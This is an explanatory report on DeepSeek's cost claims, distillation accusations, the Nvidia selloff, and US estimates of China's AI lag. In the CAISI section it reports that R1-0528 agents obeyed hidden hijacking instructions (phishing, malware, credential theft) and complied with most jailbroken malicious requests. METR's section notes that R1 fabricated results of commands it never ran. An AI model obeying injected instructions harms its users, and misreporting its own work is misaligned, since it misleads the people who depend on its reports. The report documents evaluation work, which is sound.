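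Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He runs a competing laboratory, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Sacks had less reason to, because he had cited R1 in a post defending Trump's policy. Four days after that post, he too called the $6 million figure "highly misleading", since it left out equipment and research. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* quotes the later post, which drew on the SemiAnalysis estimate.

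A fairer comparison, between final training runs, shows that DeepSeek did save a great deal of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.79 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performed about as well or worse. Design explains most of this elevenfold difference. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 used 37 billion.

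The same calculation gives a similarly low figure for an American model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which covers only the chip time and not the rest of OpenAI's costs.

Even a comparison of final training runs can mislead if it uses different prices per GPU-hour. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates by Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta used for Llama would cost about $62 million. Stanford's estimate implies a price of about $5.50, at which V3's final run would have cost about $15 million. V3 is much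 cheaper than Llama at either price, but part of the gap between $5.576 million and $170 million comes from the different hourly prices.

### DeepSeek's chips and capital spending

Nobody outside the company knows how much DeepSeek had spent in total by January 2025. The most widely quoted estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 of these were H800s, which compute as fast as the H100 but exchange data more slowly, and about 10,000 were H100s. Most of the others would have been H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent fund, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The analysts estimated spending of about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on operating them, and said they were confident that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips alone.

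These numbers are uncertain. The article counts chips that DeepSeek could use but also mentions H20s still on order, and it does not show how the analysts reached their totals. OODA Loop's summary of the article put server spending at about $1.3 billion, but the version now online gives $1.6 billion. In interviews, Amodei at first repeated the estimate as 50,000 H100s, which would be more powerful than the mix of chips SemiAnalysis had described, and later corrected himself. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 10,000 H100s because US rules had always barred their sale to China.

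DeepSeek's papers show that it had at least 2,048 H800s. Amodei valued the reported 50,000 chips at roughly $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, buying even the cluster DeepSeek acknowledges would have cost about $40 million, roughly seven times the $6 million figure. If SemiAnalysis was broadly right, DeepSeek was well equipped, with a third to half as many chips as the major American AI companies, by Amodei's guess.

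### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei accepted the $5.576 million at face value but denied that it was surprising. Developers constantly find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and in his view V3 was roughly as cheap as this trend would have led one to expect. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year.
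2. The American models that people compared with V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year older. An equally good model should therefore have cost about a quarter as much by the end of 2024.
3. V3 was weaker than those models, by a factor of about two. By this Amodei meant that it had the ability one would expect from half the training budget.
4. Four times two is eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as the American models would have been "totally normal".

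He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train but gave no exact number. If Sonnet cost about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.576 million, then V3 was on trend. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend implied.

Both factors are guesses. In 2020 Amodei's own team estimated annual progress at 1.68-fold from better algorithms alone. He raised this to about four because he thought progress had sped up and because hardware and engineering had also improved. At the older rate, the expected saving would be only 3.4-fold, and V3 would have beaten the trend unless Sonnet cost less than $19 million. The age of the American models matters too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they were half a year to a year older, and a fourfold annual trend gives only a factor of two over half a year.

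The claim that V3 was half as good is equally hard to assess, because no single factor describes how it compared with Sonnet across different tests. In the comparisons DeepSeek published with its Nature paper, V3 solved 42% of the tasks in a software engineering test, while Sonnet solved 51%. But V3 solved 39% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with Sonnet's 16%.

Meta's figures also fit the argument badly. Llama 3.1 405B came out about five months before V3. On Amodei's trend, costs would fall by less than half in that time, but V3 used a tenth of Llama's chip-hours. V3 was therefore far ahead of Meta in training efficiency. The claim that it was only on trend depends on comparisons with Anthropic and OpenAI, and only those companies know their own costs.

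Amodei had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises money on the understanding that the best models are very expensive to build. He also wrote the essay to defend export controls. Readers could inspect V3's design and measure its performance, but they could not check what Sonnet had cost or how much DeepSeek had spent on research.

Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering. One compressed the information a model must keep in memory about earlier text. DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, though Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had been doing this for some time. Amodei expected American companies to achieve similar savings soon, and he seems to have been right, since gpt-oss took fewer chip-hours to train than V3.

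### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

Amodei set aside another possible explanation for V3's low cost, that DeepSeek had distilled American models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its answers. The student can acquire abilities that took the teacher's developer years of research. The technique is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used it, with 800,000 examples, to turn six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families into reasoning models. American companies object when a competitor uses their models as teachers, which their terms of service forbid.

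In January 2025, media reports said that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek denied this to the reviewers of its Nature paper, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, the company added that V3's pre-training data came only from web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly.

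Outsiders could not confirm the denial, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he said other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's answers. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another reviewer, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that the company "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models. o1 also showed users only its final answers, so DeepSeek could not have copied its reasoning step by step.

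The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had gotten around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

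In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data the company took from American models.

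The warning lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept releasing updates under the same names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have been used for the originals. The evidence of large-scale distillation is therefore much stronger for 2025 and 2026 than for the model that caused the alarm.

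Buying OpenAI's outputs would also have added little to DeepSeek's bill. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from o1-preview, the first version of o1, so a billion tokens would have cost $60,000 at list price. Distillation mainly saves a company the cost of research its rival has already paid for. That saving could be very large, but nobody has reliably estimated it for DeepSeek.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and analysts offer other explanations for the efficiency of Chinese models. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese laboratories had found much more efficient ways to compute attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. He thought they had to look for such methods because chips were scarce, while American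 companies could use more computing.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, doubts that distillation alone can reproduce the best models, because a student model's mistakes accumulate over long tasks. If the student has a probability ε of departing from what its teacher would have done at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 1%, that chance is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A student trained only on its teacher's successful work has seldom seen how to recover from a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model practice in dealing with its own errors. Taboga does not consider this argument conclusive, since a distilled model may still score well on the short tests that make up many benchmarks.

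### What DeepSeek's models cost to use

Customers pay for a model's answers, not its training, and here DeepSeek's advantage was easier to verify. Taboga lists the prices that developers charged around the time of R1's release, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Text sent to the model | Text the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |
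| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as o1-preview. Because anyone could run R1 on rented chips, competition between hosts limited what DeepSeek could charge. But Patel and colleagues pointed out that Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model Google had released a month earlier, was even cheaper and attracted little attention. They suspected DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

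A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses many more tokens to reach an answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, therefore compared the cost of completing tasks. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, includes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates".

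By May 2026, the price advantage had moved again, in DeepSeek's favour. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, produced by a government body with a mandate to assess Chinese rivals, compared V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model found to be of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Token prices help to explain the spread. V4 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but about a fifth as much for recently processed input that had been stored, so tasks that reread the same material many times favour V4. The comparison counted only problems that both models solved, so it excludes the cost of failures.

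### Why investors sold Nvidia

Investors cared about training costs because they had valued Nvidia on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying large numbers of chips. If DeepSeek could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the usual cost, expected chip sales looked too high. The pattern of losses fits this explanation. According to Taboga, on the day Nvidia fell 17%, an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1%, while the S&P 500 lost only 1.5%. Meta, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, rose 1.9%. Taboga cautions that companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so these moves can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

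Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more to build better models, rather than buying fewer chips, because better models are worth so much. Within days, SemiAnalysis reported that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were rising.

Demand for chips then grew strongly. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies, weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of that traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume grew almost fortyfold. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use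 more of a resource overall when they can use it more efficiently. Cheaper models were only part of the cause, since reasoning models and AI agents also use far more tokens for each task.

The market reacted differently in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another Chinese model close to the best American ones. Moonshot's prices were nearer to those of its American rivals, and it did not claim that training had been unusually cheap. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell 35%. Other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also affected share prices that week. But the contrast supports the view that the six-million-dollar figure frightened Nvidia's shareholders in 2025 more than the arrival of a strong Chinese model did.

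## The claim that China was three to six months behind

Sacks's case against regulation relied on the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. A model's training cost doesn't show how long this lag is. Sacks estimated it at three to six months, while Anthropic's CEO put it at up to ten. Published estimates in 2026 still ranged from four to nine months. Most of the disagreement comes from which models people compared, which tests they used and which dates they counted from.

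### What Sacks and Anthropic compared

On 28 January 2025, Sacks called R1 "basically comparable in capabilities" to o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months earlier, but the full o1 followed on 5 December 2024, less than seven weeks before R1. Sacks's estimate of the lag was therefore right if R1 was only as good as o1-preview, but too long if it was as good as the full o1.

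Sacks repeated the range in June 2025, when he urged the administration to consider whether overly strict AI rules could stifle innovation. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, which relays a Reuters report, includes a White House clarification that Sacks meant only AI models and that Chinese AI chips were still one to two years behind.

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to US models "7-10 months older". He was comparing V3, not R1, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting from when the companies trained the models. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The gap between their release dates is only six months, because Anthropic took some time to release Sonnet and DeepSeek released V3 almost at once. Amodei thought R1 had essentially replicated o1, with similar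 results. He and Sacks were talking about different models, so they did not contradict each other.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that Amodei mixed up two versions of Sonnet. Anthropic released an improved version under the same name in October 2024, and the post argues that this was the version that beat V3 at coding. The training dates Amodei gave fit only the original, released in June. If the post is right, he combined the older version's age with the newer version's ability, which made DeepSeek look further behind.

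In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) gave the House committee on China estimates based on the company's own tests. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee, he said that R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. He said R1 had competed well in mathematics but lagged in general knowledge and science. R1-0528, an update from 28 May 2025, was about six months behind in most of the areas Anthropic tested. Clark gave no scores or method for these lags, and in the same document he asked Congress for stricter chip controls.

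### Independent tests of the 2025 models

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help, had no stake in how far behind China was. It gives a model a computer and a set of tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and pays human experts to attempt the same tasks to measure how long each one takes a person. It then works out the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

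METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes 83 such tasks. V3 had an even chance of completing those that took experts about 30 minutes, matching the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling below the October version. This supports the Hugging Face objection, but it also supports most of Amodei's estimate, because V3 matched a model that Anthropic had released six months earlier and trained before that.

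METR also checked whether V3 had memorised test questions from its training data. It used o1 to rephrase GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and obtained 18 more questions that the test's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the rephrased questions as on the originals and around 10% better on the unpublished ones, so memorisation does not explain its score.

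METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that R1 did only slightly better than V3. R1's time horizon on 76 tasks was 35 minutes, just above o1-preview's. METR was struck by how little step-by-step reasoning had helped, given R1's large gains on programming contests. On six machine learning research problems, R1 was about level with GPT-4o and far below o1. It sometimes made up the results of commands it had not run, and it was bad at recovering from its mistakes.

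METR put R1 seven months behind, although o1-preview was only four months older than R1. This is partly because METR published in March, when o1-preview was almost six months old. The comparison with GPT-4o on the research problems also suggested a longer lag, since GPT-4o had come out eight months before R1.

In June 2025 METR tested the DeepSeek models again, running each eight times on 131 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives METR's results and the index scores.

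| Model | Release | Epoch score | METR time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 130.0 | 18 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.3 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 134.1 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 136.5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 27 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 92 |
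| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 141.8 | 31 |

Epoch's score for V3 also covers an update from March 2025, so it probably flatters the original model.

R1 falls between o1-preview and o1 on both measures, which leaves open how to express its lag in months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three options. An analyst can count from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest one below it, or from a smooth line drawn through the American results. For R1 they give these lags:

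- Counting from o1, the nearest model above, the lag is about six and a half weeks. This is too short, because R1 had not reached o1's score.
- Counting from o1-preview, a model below, it is just over four months. This is too long, because R1 had passed o1-preview.
- With a smooth line, it is about four months. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, o1's three-point advantage was worth about two and a half months, and R1 came out another month and a half after o1.

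R1-0528 scored within a point of o1, which Epoch counts as a tie, nearly six months after OpenAI released o1. A lag of three to six months therefore describes DeepSeek's position in the first half of 2025 quite well.

The measurements are less precise than they look in the table. METR's uncertainty ranges, 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and 18 to 82 minutes for o1, overlap too much to show clearly which model did better. METR also spent only about one working day finding the best way to run each DeepSeek model, less than it had spent on some American models. V3's results had improved markedly when METR changed the software through which the model worked, so more effort might have raised DeepSeek's results.

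Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. R1's lag was at the short end of the range.

### Four meanings of a lead

People who say that one country leads in AI may have any of four things in mind:

- the difference between the two countries' best test scores;
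- the lag in months;
- the models that companies have built but not yet released;
- how many people and businesses use each country's models.

Stanford's AI Index mostly reports score differences. In 2023 the leading Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind on one widely used test, according to Scientific American, but the 2025 edition concluded that the American lead in quality had disappeared. The next edition again found near parity, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

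Scores on a test bunch together when it becomes too easy for the best models, so a weaker model can come within a point or two of a much stronger one. SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 447 models, found that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own scores averaged five points higher than those from independent testers, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

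Unreleased models are the hardest part of a lead to measure. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but didn't release it until April 2025. So when Sacks compared R1 with o1, OpenAI had already built a much better model. Epoch's data, which run to December 2025, contain no Chinese model that had matched o3, almost eight months after its release and nearly a year after its announcement. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those.

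A country whose models are less capable can still win users. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Cursor, an American coding software company, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents open models as part of a Chinese industrial strategy. If winning means a world that runs on American technology, as Sacks has said, adoption is more relevant than the lag in months.

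### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI began with DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which it compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public tests and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST did not express the result as a lag in months.

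CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models or turn them against their users:

- In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
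- In jailbreaking, a user words a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

Anthropic's tests also found that DeepSeek's models were more likely to help with dangerous requests. Clark reported that R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. These results show how much effort DeepSeek had put into safeguards, not how capable its models were. Refusal rates are also less informative for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

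Lutnick said in the announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That was fair for the hard software and cyber tasks, but it did not apply to China as a whole, because DeepSeek no longer had China's best model. Epoch gives V3.1 a score of 138.5, slightly below the original R1. Alibaba's Qwen3, which CAISI did not test, had reached 145.3 in July.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

CAISI did give a lag in its next evaluation, published in May 2026. It found DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The main results, in percentages of tasks solved, compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6:

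| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
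| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, averaging 96% against 98%. On the tests of cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and porting programs between programming languages (PortBench), it averaged 41% against 76%. The reported gap between the models could therefore be 2 percentage points or 35, depending on which of these groups of tests was used.

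To combine such different results, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = sigmoid(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above the difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best explained which models had solved which tasks. It gave equal weight to each of the five subjects. For its chart of progress over time, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

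CAISI then converted abilities into points, with every 200 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by three. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of one to one. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800:

(1,260 − 800) / 200 = 2.3

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times V4's, which does not mean that it solved 12 times as many tasks. The gap in their chances of success depended on how hard the task was. The statistical model predicts a 58% chance for GPT-5.5 on a task where V4 had a 10% chance, 93% where V4 had 50%, and 99% where V4 had 90%.

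The method converts this difference into months by comparing V4 with earlier American models. V4 was at about the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old, so V4 was eight months behind. The eight-month lag and the twelvefold difference in odds describe the same result, because American models had improved that much in those eight months.

### How far to trust CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. The Decoder also cites the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which shows a fairly steady gap between the countries, while CAISI's chart shows the gap widening.

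But CAISI's precautions make it unlikely that it picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so no developer could easily have trained on them. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it ran the model properly. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to publish, and SPAR's comparison suggests that developers everywhere report flattering scores.

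The size of the lag still depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI developed two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst, and it estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It ran all models through the same simple agent software, which makes the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others. None of this shows bias, but a different and equally reasonable set of tests could have produced a lag some months shorter or longer.

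Epoch AI's average lag of seven months since 2023 is close to CAISI's figure. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, however, and for early 2026 Epoch found that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average. They were also eight points behind on Epoch's index, which would amount to nearly seven months at the earlier pace of 14 points a year, so even one index can yield quite different lags.

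The dispute over whether the gap is widening may also be partly about whether to measure it in time or in ability. If Chinese models stay eight months behind while American progress speeds up, the difference in ability grows but the lag does not. NIST itself describes the American lead as roughly eight months over time, which is a steady lag.

### The record to November 2026

CAISI's next result was better for China. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability about equal to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. These findings suggest that CAISI was not trying to make Chinese models look weak.

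Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored only 42% on PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have prepared the model for. That was no better than V4, and below Opus 4.8 at 61% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 80%. GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's earlier models, and none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The poor security CAISI had found in 2025 was therefore a weakness of DeepSeek's models, not of Chinese models in general.

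Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. CAISI tested its cyber abilities together with the UK's AI Security Institute, known as UK AISI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on 20 of 41 flaws on average.
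- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, in 32 steps. K3 got as far as step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

In cybersecurity tests, K3 was well behind the best American models, although it could already attack a small, badly defended network by itself. The simulated network had no defenders, and the results cover only cybersecurity, so they do not measure the overall lag.

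Score comparisons from the same months were much more favourable to China. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the year before. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributes the change largely to GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. But in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

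These numbers can all be right, because the 3% gap is a difference in scores and the nine months is a length of time. How many months a few points correspond to depends on how fast the frontier is moving and how hard the tests are, as V4's results in mathematics and cybersecurity show. Bloomberg Intelligence also measured models already on the market, while Ahmed was writing about where Chinese developers might be heading.

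Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made, because the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. An estimate made just after a major Chinese release will therefore be shorter than one made just before. Sacks made his estimate eight days after R1 came out.

### Which of the 2025 estimates stood up

Sacks's estimate of three to six months was a good one in January 2025. He overstated R1's ability somewhat, since it matched o1 in mathematics but not on METR's long practical tasks. His range still held in June, though only just. In Anthropic's tests, R1-0528 was about six months behind, and METR likened DeepSeek's mid-2025 models to the American frontier of late 2024.

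He was less accurate about the trend. In January he said Chinese companies were "catching up very, very fast", but the lag did not keep shrinking. Epoch's scores imply that it was back to about four months in July 2025, when Qwen3 passed a Gemini model that Google had released in March. By December the lag was well over seven months, because no Chinese model had matched o3. CAISI estimated it at eight months in spring 2026 and six in summer. Clark's description of R1's gain as temporary was closer to what happened.

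Amodei's figure of seven to ten months has also held up as an estimate for V3 based on training dates, but it was too long for R1, the model that had caused the alarm. His choice of V3 suited his argument that DeepSeek was less impressive than people thought, just as Sacks's choice of o1 suited an argument about urgency.

Later official statements were harder to reconcile. Three months after Sacks said that China was three to six months behind, Lutnick described DeepSeek as far behind. In January 2026 Trump said, "We're leading China by a lot." PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* contrasted this with experts' view that China was only months behind in AI, although the American lead in chips was larger. Sacks had cited a small US lead to argue against strict regulation, while Lutnick cited a large one to warn buyers away from foreign AI. Data on the lag in months could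 support Sacks's claim, and results from the hardest software and cyber tests could support Lutnick's.

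## Chip export controls and bans on Chinese models

Sacks treated a short American lead as a reason to lift rules on American companies. Others responded to the same Chinese model by asking the government to further restrict the chips China could buy and the Chinese software Americans could use. Two days after Sacks's post, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to import Chinese AI. The Trump administration tightened chip controls in April 2025, loosened them that summer, and retightened some of them in November 2026.

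### Which chips China could buy, and when

The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both total processing power and interconnect speed, as Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, explained in testimony to the House science committee. Interconnect speed is the rate at which chips pass data to one another, and it matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the interconnect of the H100, its best chip at the time, to below the limit. The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND.

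Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's computing performance, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly. This makes it poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model). Reasoning models such as R1 made inference more important.

| Chip | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|
| A100 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H100 | No |
| H800 | Yes, until October 2023 |
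| H20 | Yes, until April 2025; under licence after the July 2025 reversal |
| H200 | Under licence from January 2026 |

DeepSeek could have acquired most of its reported chips lawfully. Its parent fund bought 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and Nvidia could still sell it H800s for about a year after those controls began. ChinaTalk quotes Amodei as saying that only the H100s, if DeepSeek had any, must have come through smugglers or a shell company in another country.

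### The case for tighter controls

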